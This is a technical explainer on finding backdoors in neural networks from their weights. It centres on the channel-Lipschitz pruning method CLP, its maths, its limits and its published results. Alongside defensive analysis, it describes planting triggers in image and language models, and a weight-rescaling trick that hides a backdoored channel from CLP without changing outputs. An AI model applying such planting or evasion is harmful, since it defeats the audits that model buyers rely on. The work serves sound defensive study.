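# Detecting backdoors from neural network weights alone: channel Lipschitz constants in convolutional networks, and why transformers differ

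## Backdoors and what an auditor can learn from weights

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training sets them. A downloaded network is mostly a file of these weights. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network does its ordinary job. Most methods for finding backdoors need example inputs, but a smaller family tries to find them from the weights alone.

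*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) established the usual form of backdoor attack on image classifiers. The attacker picks a small patch, such as the 3-by-3-pixel white square in a bottom corner used as an example in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a survey by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024). The attacker then pastes the patch into some of the training pictures and changes their labels to a single class, say "airplane". The trained network still tells cats from trucks, but it classifies any picture with the square in that corner as an airplane. Gu and colleagues also built a road-sign version, in which a yellow sticky note on a stop sign makes the network classify it as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained a backdoored American sign network to recognise Swedish signs, and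 the new network's accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tunes a small language model (that is, trains an existing model further) on questions about capital cities in which the user also suggests an answer. The model should answer correctly even when the suggestion is wrong, but some of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and reward agreement with the user. After training, if the user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model normally answers Lima but endorses Quito when the phrase is present. Its ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase.

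Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy measure how well a backdoor works. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker needs both to be high, because the model's owner would notice if clean accuracy dropped. Khilar counts a backdoor as working when ASR is near 1.00 and clean accuracy is unchanged, at about 0.88 for these models.

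The meaning of ASR and clean accuracy depends on the task. On a test set of ten equally common classes, a network with no backdoor already reaches an ASR of 10% if the count includes pictures that belong to the target class. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) study a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They define "clean accuracy" as the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English, so a model can score perfectly while writing terrible English. An auditor cannot measure ASR without the trigger, which only the attacker has. Every ASR in the research literature comes from someone who planted the backdoor or knew what it was.

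### The poisoner and the supplier

Dunnett and colleagues separate two kinds of attacker, and the difference matters a good deal for anyone reading weights.

One kind of attacker only poisons the training data, and someone else, who may be entirely honest, trains the model as usual. Souly and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text that included a fixed number of documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This kind of attacker doesn't set the weights directly, so the training algorithm determines where in the network the backdoor ends up and what trace it leaves.

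The other attacker supplies the finished model. Gu and colleagues assume the supplier can change the training procedure in any way, or write the weights by hand, as long as the network has the architecture the buyer ordered and passes the buyer's accuracy check. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos planted a backdoor in a large language model by editing a handful of its neurons, with no retraining. A supplier can also run the auditor's test on the weights before shipping them and adjust them until they pass. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, a supplier can defeat every efficient test.

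The buyer usually can't tell which attacker, if any, planted a backdoor. A model from a reputable developer may carry one because somebody poisoned a web page that the developer scraped. If a detection method does well on models with poisoned training data, that is evidence that it can detect backdoors planted by data poisoners. The same evidence applies to backdoors planted by a supplier only if the supplier didn't try to hide them.

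### What the auditor has to work with

Using other people's weights is common. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants did so. The weights rarely come with their training data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the multi-year American intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations take models from vendors and open repositories, often with little or no view of the data used to train them. A buyer with some test data can check a model's accuracy on clean inputs, but a well-made backdoor is designed to leave that accuracy intact.

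Khilar also argues against running the model, because a suspect model may misbehave on an input nobody has guessed. The strength of this argument depends on the model. An image classifier in a sealed environment can do little harm, while a language model with access to a terminal can do more. Downloaded files do warrant some caution. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers appended a Windows trojan to the end of the model file and altered the chat template, the text that wraps each user's prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack the trojan. This attack did not require changing the weights, so a method that reads only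 weights would have missed it.

Detection can also be too slow for a site that hosts millions of models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse, a well-known method that searches for a possible trigger for each class, needs over eight days for a network with 250 classes.

Backdoor detection methods differ in what they need besides the suspect model's weights, and much confusion about how well they work comes from comparing methods that need different inputs.

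| What the auditor holds | What it allows | Does the suspect run? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect weights alone | Comparing parts of the network with one another, such as one channel with the rest of its layer | No |
| Weights and synthetic inputs | Feeding in noise or computer-made inputs and looking for a class that responds too strongly | Yes |
| Weights and a trusted base model | Subtracting the base model's weights, which leaves only what later training changed | Not necessarily |
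| Weights and a labelled collection of other models | Training a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones | Not necessarily |
| Weights and clean data | Searching for triggers on real examples, or repairing the model by further training | Usually |

Here, a "weights-only" method uses the suspect network's stored parameters and never runs the network. A "data-free" method uses no real training or test examples but may still run the network on random noise, as several of the methods that Yu and colleagues review do.

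The rows are not cumulative. A trusted base model helps greatly with a fine-tuned language model, but an image network that its supplier trained from scratch has no base model to compare against. The model scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) skips its weight comparison when reference weights are missing. Labelled collections can also take a lot of computation to build. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes that one prominent detector of this type requires its user to train thousands of models first.

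Detectors said to use "weights alone" often also need a threshold that someone calibrated earlier on other networks. Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, but it does run the trusted base model, and it needs at least five clean fine-tunes of that base to establish what normal looks like. The detector by Yu and colleagues reads only the suspect's final layer, but it compares what it finds with a predefined distribution of clean scores, which presumably comes from clean models.

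### Verdict, removal and recovery

An auditor may want to find out whether a model has a backdoor, remove it, or identify its trigger. An auditor who succeeds at one of these tasks may learn nothing about the others.

The detector by Yu and colleagues reports whether a network has a backdoor and, if so, names the class to which the backdoor sends its inputs. It does not change the network or show what the trigger looks like. CLP, the method Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) present in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, uses the weights alone to choose which channels to delete. It returns a modified network without a verdict on whether the original had a backdoor, and it can delete channels from a clean network too.

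Khilar's method tries to recover the trigger. Given the "Quartz ledger:" model, it ranks all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and puts "ledger" first. This recovery is incomplete, since "ledger" is one of four pieces of the phrase, and the auditor still has to guess the rest and run the model to test each guess. Knowing which weights revealed the trigger also wasn't enough to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, ASR was still 0.97. The method finds a correlate of the trigger in those weights, but the backdoor is implemented at least partly elsewhere in the model.

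Removal is the hardest of the three tasks for a buyer to check, because measuring ASR before and after a repair requires knowing the trigger. A researcher who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, and can compare the drop in ASR with any loss in clean accuracy. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They conclude after the TrojAI programme that the repairs it tried can reduce the threat, but can't make anyone certain that a model is clean.

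A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of clean models would still raise about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned. It is also not always clear which models count as clean. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these much like planted ones, so a strange pattern in the weights may point to a real weakness that nobody put there. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* also notes that weight anomalies do not by themselves establish malicious intent.

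### Channels, norms and Lipschitz constants

Detecting a backdoor from weights requires measuring how strongly part of a network can respond to its input. Four definitions are enough for this.

A convolutional layer, the basic component of many image networks, slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter is a block of weights, and applying one filter at every position gives one output map, which is a channel. At a single position, channel $k$ has the value

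$$f_k(x) = w_k x + b_k,$$

where $x$ lists the input values under the filter, $w_k$ lists the filter's weights, and $b_k$ is a fixed offset.

The norm of a vector is its length in the ordinary geometric sense:

$$\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_n^2}.$$

It also gives the distance between two pictures if we treat each picture as a list of pixel values. In a greyscale picture where black is 0 and white is 1, putting a white 3-by-3 square over a black corner changes nine values by 1 each, so the new picture is a distance of $\sqrt{9} = 3$ from the original.

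The spectral norm of a matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

$$\sigma(W) = \max_{z \neq 0} \frac{\|Wz\|_2}{\|z\|_2}.$$

For the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

the vector $(1, 0)$ becomes $(3, 0)$, three times as long, and $(0, 1)$ shrinks to half its length. The vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 0.5)$, which is about 2.15 times as long as before. No vector does better than a factor of 3, so the spectral norm is 3. For any diagonal matrix it is the largest diagonal entry, ignoring signs.

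The Lipschitz constant extends this idea from matrices to functions in general. For a function $g$, it is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le L \, \|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

When the input to $g$ changes, the output changes by at most $L$ times as much, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$. If $g$ multiplies its input by a matrix and adds an offset, the offset cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the matrix.

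Suppose the map from the whole picture to one channel has a Lipschitz constant of 2. When the white square appears in the corner, that channel's output can change by at most $2 \times 3 = 6$. A channel that reacts strongly to a small patch must therefore have a large Lipschitz constant. Zheng and colleagues build CLP on this observation. But a large constant guarantees only that some change to the input has a large effect, and that change may have nothing to do with a trigger or even resemble a picture.

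## How the channel Lipschitz bound is derived and computed

CLP is based on the Lipschitz constant of the map from the input image to a single channel, which Zheng and colleagues call the channel Lipschitz constant (CLC). Its exact value is usually impractical to compute. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant is generally NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. An upper bound is much easier to compute from the weights.

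### From the whole network to one channel

Write a network with $D$ layers as a chain of functions,

$$F = f^{(D)} \circ \phi \circ f^{(D-1)} \circ \cdots \circ \phi \circ f^{(1)},$$

which reads from right to left. Each $f^{(i)}$ multiplies its input by a matrix $W^{(i)}$ and adds an offset. Between layers comes an activation function $\phi$, which acts on each number separately. In the networks that Zheng and colleagues study it is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

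If one function follows another, their Lipschitz constants multiply:

$$\|g(h(x)) - g(h(x'))\|_2 \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2 \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)\,\|x - x'\|_2 .$$

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm. The whole network's constant is therefore at most the product of its linear layers' spectral norms.

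For channel $k$ of layer $l$, stop the chain at layer $l$ and keep only the row $w_k^{(l)}$ of the matrix that produces this channel. The spectral norm of a single row is just its length, so

$$\mathrm{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big) \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

Zheng and colleagues call the right-hand side the UCLC, for "upper bound of the channel Lipschitz constant".

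The UCLC can be far above the CLC because a product of norms allows for the worst case, where the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer triples its first coordinate and halves its second. In the next layer, channel A reads the first coordinate with weight 1, and channel B reads the second with weight 1.2. The UCLC is 3 for A and 3.6 for B, but the CLC is 3 for A and 0.6 for B, so the bound ranks the two channels in the wrong order.

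In a deep network, the product can be far larger than the true constant. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Virmaux and Scaman that if the directions successive layers stretch most were random and independent, the product would overshoot the true constant by a factor of about $\pi$ at each junction between layers. With 18 layers, that comes to $\pi^{17}$, or roughly 280 million. Real layers are not independent, so the figure is only a guide, but a UCLC is still not an estimate of how strongly a channel actually responds.

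All channels in layer $l$ have the same product of earlier norms in their UCLC. Call this product $C$. Multiplying every score in the layer by $C$ also multiplies the scores' mean and standard deviation by $C$, so the same channels stand out with or without it. Zheng and colleagues therefore leave the product out of CLP and compare only the norms of the filters within each layer.

This shortcut also makes the argument work for networks that are not simple chains. ResNet-18, the main network in the CLP experiments, has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Luo and colleagues give the bound for such a block as $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(\phi_{\text{block}})$, where $\phi_{\text{block}}$ is the part that the connection skips. If eight blocks in a row each had a skipped part with constant 2, the bound would be $3^8 = 6561$. A product that ignored the skip connections would give $2^8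 = 256$, which would not be a valid bound. This error does not affect CLP, because all channels in a layer receive the same input, so the earlier layers contribute the same factor to each channel.

The drawback is that the decision to delete a filter does not depend on the earlier layers, even though they determine whether any image can activate that filter. The procedure is nearly the same as simply deleting unusually large filters, which requires no knowledge of Lipschitz constants.

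### The procedure

CLP has one setting, the number $u$. Given a network and a value of $u$, it works as follows.

1. Merge each batch-normalisation layer into the convolution before it.
2. Write each filter as a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per position in the kernel (the small window that the filter covers). A 3-by-3 filter that reads 64 input channels becomes a 64-by-9 matrix.
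3. Take the largest singular value of that matrix as the channel's score $\sigma_k$.
4. In each layer, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores, and mark every channel with $\sigma_k > \mu + u s$.
5. After going through all the layers, set the marked filters to zero.

Zheng and colleagues use $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and $u = 5$ on the larger Tiny ImageNet. The procedure computes all the scores from the original weights and does not rescore the layer after deleting channels.

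### Batch normalisation and what it remembers

Batch normalisation is a step that shifts and rescales each channel so that its values have a standard average and spread. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of pictures. It also keeps running averages of both, which the finished network uses instead. If $m_k$ and $v_k$ are the running mean and variance of channel $k$, the channel's output after normalisation is

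$$\hat f_k(x) = \gamma_k\,\frac{w_k x + b_k - m_k}{\sqrt{v_k + \epsilon}} + \beta_k ,$$

where training sets $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every quantity except $x$ is a fixed number, so this is still a filter plus an offset:

$$\hat w_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{v_k + \epsilon}}\,w_k, \qquad \hat b_k = \beta_k + \frac{\gamma_k\,(b_k - m_k)}{\sqrt{v_k + \epsilon}} .$$

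Zheng and colleagues treat the convolution and its normalisation as one linear layer for this reason. CLP scores the merged weights $\hat w_k$, and merging can change a score a lot. For example, two filters of norm 1 with $\gamma_k = 1$ have merged norms of about 1 and 5 if their running variances are 1 and 0.04.

The running variance measures how much the channel's output varied over the training pictures. The auditor needs no data, but the scores depend on a small summary of the training set stored in the model file, with one mean and one variance per channel. If the training set was poisoned, these statistics were computed partly from the poisoned pictures.

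This may be part of why the method works. Imagine a filter whose output, before normalisation, is 0 on ordinary pictures and $A$ on pictures with the trigger. If a share $q$ of the training pictures have the trigger, the variance is $q(1-q)A^2$, and normalisation with $\gamma_k = 1$ turns the jump of $A$ into a jump of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} .$$

Dividing by a small spread amplifies rare features. The factor is 2 for a feature present in half the pictures, about 3.3 for one present in 10% of them, and about 10 for one present in 1%. The merged norm grows by the same factor. Real channels are more complicated, and training can produce a small $\gamma_k$ that cancels the effect. The calculation also applies to rare features that nobody planted.

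Merging also matters when deleting a channel. If an implementation zeroes the filter but leaves the offset $\hat b_k$ in place, the channel can no longer respond to a trigger, but it still feeds a constant into the next layer, and that constant may differ from the channel's usual output on clean pictures.

### The computed score is not an upper bound

The formula for the UCLC requires the norm of a channel's map over a whole picture. The matrix of this map has one row for each position of the filter, with the filter's weights in the columns for the pixels it covers and zeros elsewhere. For a complete layer, the matrix is huge. In an example from *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019), a layer that applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to colour pictures 224 pixels wide has a matrix with 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

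Zheng and colleagues avoid it by using the small reshaped matrix from step 2. They call this an approximation and find the results acceptable, but they still call the computed value an "upper bound", and a small example shows that it is not always one.

Take a filter that reads two input channels, $a$ and $b$, at two neighbouring positions. Its weights are $(3, 0)$ on $a$ and $(0, 4)$ on $b$, so the reshaped matrix is

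$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its spectral norm is 4. The output at position $j$ is $3a_j + 4b_{j+1}$. Set $a_j = 0.6$ and $b_{j+1} = 0.8$, with zeros everywhere else. This input has length 1, and the output is $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$. No other input does better, since each input value enters only one output and $|3a + 4b|$ is never more than 5 times the length of $(a, b)$. The channel's true gain, meaning the most it can stretch its layer's input, is therefore 5, while the supposed upper bound is 4.

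The reason is that the largest singular value of the reshaped matrix covers only inputs in which every input channel has the same spatial pattern, differing only in strength, but here the best input needs $a$ active at one position and $b$ at the other.

For a kernel of height $h$ and width $w$, the quantities always come in this order:

$$\sigma_k \;\le\; \|w_k\|_2 \;\le\; \text{true gain} \;\le\; \sqrt{hw}\;\sigma_k .$$

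The left inequality holds because the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds the Euclidean norm of its entries. The middle one holds because the output at a single position can already reach a gain of $\|w_k\|_2$. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) uses the same step for whole layers. The right inequality follows from a theorem by Singla and Feizi, which bounds the norm of a convolution by $\sqrt{hw}$ times the norm of any of four reshaped matrices. With a single output channel, one of the four is the transpose of CLP's matrix. In the example, this gives a bound of $\sqrt{2} \times 4 \approx 5.66$, which is above 5.

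Singla and Feizi proved their theorem for convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image, but ordinary networks usually pad the edges with zeros instead. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) gives bounds of the same form without assuming wrapping, and the theorem of Grishina and colleagues covers zero padding.

The score is therefore a lower bound on the true gain. For a 3-by-3 kernel, the true gain is between one and three times the score. Multiplying each score by $\sqrt{hw}$ would give an upper bound, and CLP would still delete the same channels because all filters in a layer have the same size.

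It would not put the channels in the right order, though. A filter with a single non-zero weight of 4.5 has a score and a true gain of 4.5. CLP ranks it higher than the filter above, which scores 4 but has a true gain of 5.

The shortfall is large in practice, at least for whole layers. Singla and Feizi computed an exact norm of 7.48 for the last convolution of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The reshaping that corresponds to CLP's gives only about 2.5 before it is multiplied by the correcting factor of 3. For the first layer, the exact norm is 15.92 and the uncorrected value is about 11. Because these norms are for complete layers rather than single channels, we can't tell from them how often CLP ranks channels wrongly.

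Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work by Yoshida and Miyato as a precedent for reshaping, but according to Singla and Feizi, that line of work uses a different shape, with one row for each output channel. A single channel then becomes one long row, whose norm is its length $\|w_k\|_2$, as in the UCLC formula. This gives 5 in the example, which happens to be correct, and it takes less computation because it needs no singular values. However, it isn't a bound in general. A filter with weights $(1, 1)$ on one input channel has length 1.41, but it nearly doubles its input on a long stretch of identical pixels. All these numbers agree only for a 1-by-1 kernel, which ResNet-18 uses in some of its skip connections.

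### Where the cut falls

Suppose a layer has 64 channels, 63 of them with norm 1 and one with norm 2. The mean is $65/64 \approx 1.016$ and the standard deviation is about 0.124. With $u = 3$ the cut falls at

$$1.016 + 3 \times 0.124 \approx 1.39,$$

so CLP deletes the channel with norm 2 and keeps the rest. With $u = 5$ the cut rises to about 1.64, and the outlier still goes.

The result changes when several channels share the raised norm. Let a fraction $p$ of the channels have norm $1 + d$ and the others norm 1. The mean is $1 + pd$ and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The number of standard deviations between a raised channel and the mean is

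$$\frac{(1 + d) - (1 + pd)}{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} .$$

The height $d$ cancels, so the result is the same whether the raised channels are twice or a thousand times as large as their neighbours. With $u = 3$, CLP deletes them only if $(1-p)/p$ is more than 9, so $p$ must be below 10%. In a layer of 64 channels, it deletes all the equally raised channels if there are six, but none if there are seven. With $u = 5$, the limit is about 3.8%, so CLP deletes both if there are two, but none if there are three.

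These limits hold even when the channels' norms differ. Cantelli's inequality implies that fewer than $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above their mean, so with $u = 3$, CLP always deletes less than a tenth of a layer's channels. This protects clean accuracy, but if a backdoor is spread over a tenth or more of the channels, some of them will remain whatever their norms are.

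A channel with a very large norm can also cause CLP to miss one with a moderately large norm. In a layer with 62 channels of norm 1, one of norm 2 and one of norm 10, the largest channel raises the standard deviation to about 1.12 and the threshold to about 4.5. CLP deletes the channel with norm 10 but keeps the one with norm 2, which it would have deleted if the larger one were absent. A second run on the pruned network would delete it, but the published algorithm runs only once.

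The method also never prunes anything from a layer with ten or fewer channels when $u = 3$, because a single outlier among $K$ channels can be at most $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations above the mean.

Zheng and colleagues describe their threshold as a common cutoff for outliers in a Gaussian distribution. If the scores in a clean network were Gaussian, about 0.135% would lie above the cutoff at $u = 3$. ResNet-18 has 4,800 convolutional channels, counting those in its skip connections, so CLP would delete about six of them from a network with no backdoor. At $u = 5$ it would almost certainly delete none. But the derivation doesn't imply that filter norms are Gaussian, and a layer with a few naturally large filters will lose more channels.

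The choice of $u$ also affects whether the method is really data-free. BackdoorBench's *defense.clp*, which documents CLP in a widely used set of backdoor experiments, describes an implementation that accepts a range of values for $u$, loads backdoor test data, and reports ASR and accuracy. A researcher can use this sweep to find the best value, but a buyer without the trigger has to choose $u$ beforehand.

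### The same function with different norms

Better arithmetic would not remove a more basic difficulty. For any positive number $c$, ReLU satisfies $\phi(cz) = c\,\phi(z)$. Take channel $k$ and multiply its filter and its offset by $c$. Then divide by $c$ every weight in the next layer that reads this channel. If $a$ is one of those weights, its contribution to the next layer is

$$\frac{a}{c}\,\phi(c\,w_k x + c\,b_k) = a\,\phi(w_k x + b_k),$$

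exactly as before. The network gives the same output for every input, with or without a trigger, but the norm of channel $k$ is now $c$ times what it was.

In the layer with 63 channels at norm 1 and one at norm 2, scaling the outlier by $c = 1/2$ gives all 64 channels norm 1. CLP then deletes nothing, and ASR is unchanged. In the next layer, the weights applied to this channel double. If the squared length of each filter there was divided equally among its 64 input channels, every filter becomes about 2.3% longer, so none stands out. Scaling by $c = 2$ can make a harmless channel in a clean network look suspicious.

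With batch normalisation, the change goes into $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ instead of the filter. It takes no data and no retraining.

The exact CLC would have the same problem, because it too is multiplied by $c$. The scale of a signal inside a network is arbitrary, since the next layer can divide its weights for that signal by $c$ and leave the output unchanged. Multiplying each channel's norm by the norm of its outgoing weights would give a score that doesn't depend on $c$. Luo and colleagues mention recent work by Gonon and colleagues on whole-network bounds that such rescaling leaves unchanged, but CLP's score doesn't include the outgoing weights.

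The norm may still be informative in a network trained in the ordinary way. Many training recipes penalise the sum of squared weights, and for a given function this sum is smallest when each channel's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large. Batch normalisation also ties a channel's scale to the training data, so ordinary training on poisoned data doesn't set the scales arbitrarily. Even then, the size of a channel's weights is only loosely connected to its importance. He, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Feature Variance Ratio-Guided Channel Pruning for Deep Convolutional Network Acceleration* that the two can vary independently in modern networks. A supplier who edits the weights after training can choose any scales.

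Skip connections partly restrict this freedom. Where a network adds two signals, both must be on the same scale, so rescaling only one changes the function. Each of ResNet-18's eight blocks has two convolutions in a row, and only the second reads the channels of the first, so 1,920 of the network's 4,800 channels can be rescaled individually. The others feed into additions, which tie each channel's scale to that of the channels in the same position in two other layers.

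To shrink an outlier in such a group, one has to shrink its two partners by the same factor and enlarge all the weights applied to their outputs, which leaves the function unchanged. CLP deletes only channels with unusually high norms, so it does not delete the two shrunken partners.

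## What the original pruning experiments found

A supplier can change a filter's norm without changing what the network does, so the derivation alone doesn't prove that backdoor channels have large norms. Zheng and colleagues tested whether they do in normally trained networks. In one backdoored network, they compared how strongly each channel reacted to the trigger with the channel's UCLC. They then ran CLP on a range of backdoored networks and measured how much of each backdoor remained.

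### Trigger-activated change

To measure a channel's reaction, Zheng and colleagues run each test picture through the network twice, with and without the trigger, and record how far the channel's output map moves. The average over the test pictures is the trigger-activated change (TAC):

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \big\|F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\|_2 .$$

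Here $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the output map of channel $k$ in layer $l$, $\delta(x)$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test pictures. If the trigger moves a channel's map by a distance of 4 on one picture and 6 on another, the channel's TAC over the two pictures is 5.

A channel with a high TAC must have a high CLC, but the reverse need not hold. The score that CLP computes is also neither the CLC nor a true bound on it, so experiments are needed to measure how well the score tracks TAC.

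Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor that makes the network assign every triggered picture to one class. They plotted each channel's UCLC against its TAC, with a separate plot for each of the 20 convolutional layers. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. In some layers, a few channels have a far higher TAC than the rest, and most of these also have an unusually high UCLC. CLP would keep any channel that reacts strongly to the trigger without having an unusually high UCLC. All 20 plots come from a single network with one of the simplest attacks.

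A correlation coefficient might not have settled much, because one channel far out on both axes can produce a high correlation by itself, even if the other channels in the layer are scattered at random. Such a pattern could still be enough for CLP, which only has to catch the extreme channels. It would be more useful to know how many high-TAC channels and how many harmless ones lie above CLP's threshold, but Zheng and colleagues report neither number.

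Later papers give reasons to doubt that UCLC matches TAC closely. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write that the scores existing methods use to pick out backdoor neurons often agree poorly with TAC, a claim they make about five methods as a group, including CLP. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured ten attacks and warn that a channel with a high UCLC may have nothing to do with the trigger. In their CIFAR-10 networks with 5% of the training pictures poisoned, BadNets and WaNet (an attack that slightly warps the picture) had similar UCLC values, 6.59 and 6.33, but their TAC values were 3.90 and 10.7. These figures compare whole networks, and the two measures come from different layers, so they don't contradict the scatter plots, but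 they do make it risky to treat UCLC as a general substitute for TAC.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't compute TAC, which requires adding the trigger to pictures. Zheng and colleagues therefore use it only to study backdoors they planted themselves. Tajalli and colleagues list what each of their measures requires, and only UCLC needs just the weights.

Researchers still use TAC, but its definition varies. Iwahana and colleagues average the signed change in a neuron's output, so a neuron scores zero if the trigger raises its output on half the pictures and lowers it equally on the other half. The same neuron would score high under the 2022 definition. Iwahana and colleagues also try to estimate TAC without the trigger, by using clean pictures to find the smallest shift in the network's last internal layer that would send all of them to a given class. *Reliable Poisoned Sample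 Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) measures a backdoor's strength by averaging the network's highest TAC values, and finds a correlation of 0.71 between this measure and how well detectors pick out poisoned samples. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies the idea to language models by averaging the change in a whole layer's activations, and checks whether two triggers push the layer in similar directions.

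### Fourteen backdoored networks

The main experiments apply CLP to ResNet-18 networks with seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet. Six of the attacks are the same on both datasets:

- BadNets with a single target class, using a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 5 by 5 on Tiny ImageNet
- the Trojan attack, which designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network
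- the clean-label attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned pictures unchanged
- the blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the picture
- the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for every picture
- WaNet

The seventh attack on CIFAR-10 is an "all-to-all" version of BadNets, in which the trigger causes the network to assign each image to the class after its true one. The seventh attack on Tiny ImageNet is a sample-specific attack, which needs larger images than CIFAR-10 has. By default, the attacker poisons 10% of the training images.

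Zheng and colleagues compared CLP with four other repair methods. Plain fine-tuning trains the network further on clean data. Fine-pruning first removes channels that barely activate on clean images, then fine-tunes. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses a fine-tuned copy of the network to guide the repair, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that most affect the output when perturbed. These four methods used 1% of the training data (500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet), while CLP used no images. Zheng and colleagues tuned the four methods' settings following the original papers.

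The table gives the results for CLP. "Accuracy lost" is the fall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ASR before and after (%) | Accuracy lost | Tiny ImageNet: ASR before and after (%) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 100.00 → 1.38 | 0.40 | 99.89 → 0.61 | 0.05 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89 → 1.06 | 0.91 | not tested | |
| Trojan | 100.00 → 2.06 | 0.52 | 99.99 → 0.77 | 0.23 |
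| Clean-label | 100.00 → 2.84 | 1.25 | 84.74 → 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Blended | 99.62 → 1.90 | 0.10 | 99.70 → 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Input-aware | 97.91 → 9.88 | 1.09 | 98.28 → 8.70 | 2.31 |
| WaNet | 99.67 → 0.56 | 0.44 | 99.92 → 1.57 | 1.24 |
| Sample-specific | not tested | | 99.78 → 0.42 | 3.02 |
| Average | 98.72 → 2.81 | 0.67 | 97.47 → 1.89 | 1.04 |

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.43% to 62.39% on Tiny ImageNet.

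Even a network with no backdoor would have an ASR above zero. Zheng and colleagues exclude pictures that already belong to the target class, so a clean network's ASR reflects only ordinary errors. If a CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6% of pictures and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.7% of pictures to any given wrong class. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and an error rate of about 38%, the figure is about 0.2%. Most of the ASRs after pruning are within a few percentage points of these rates.

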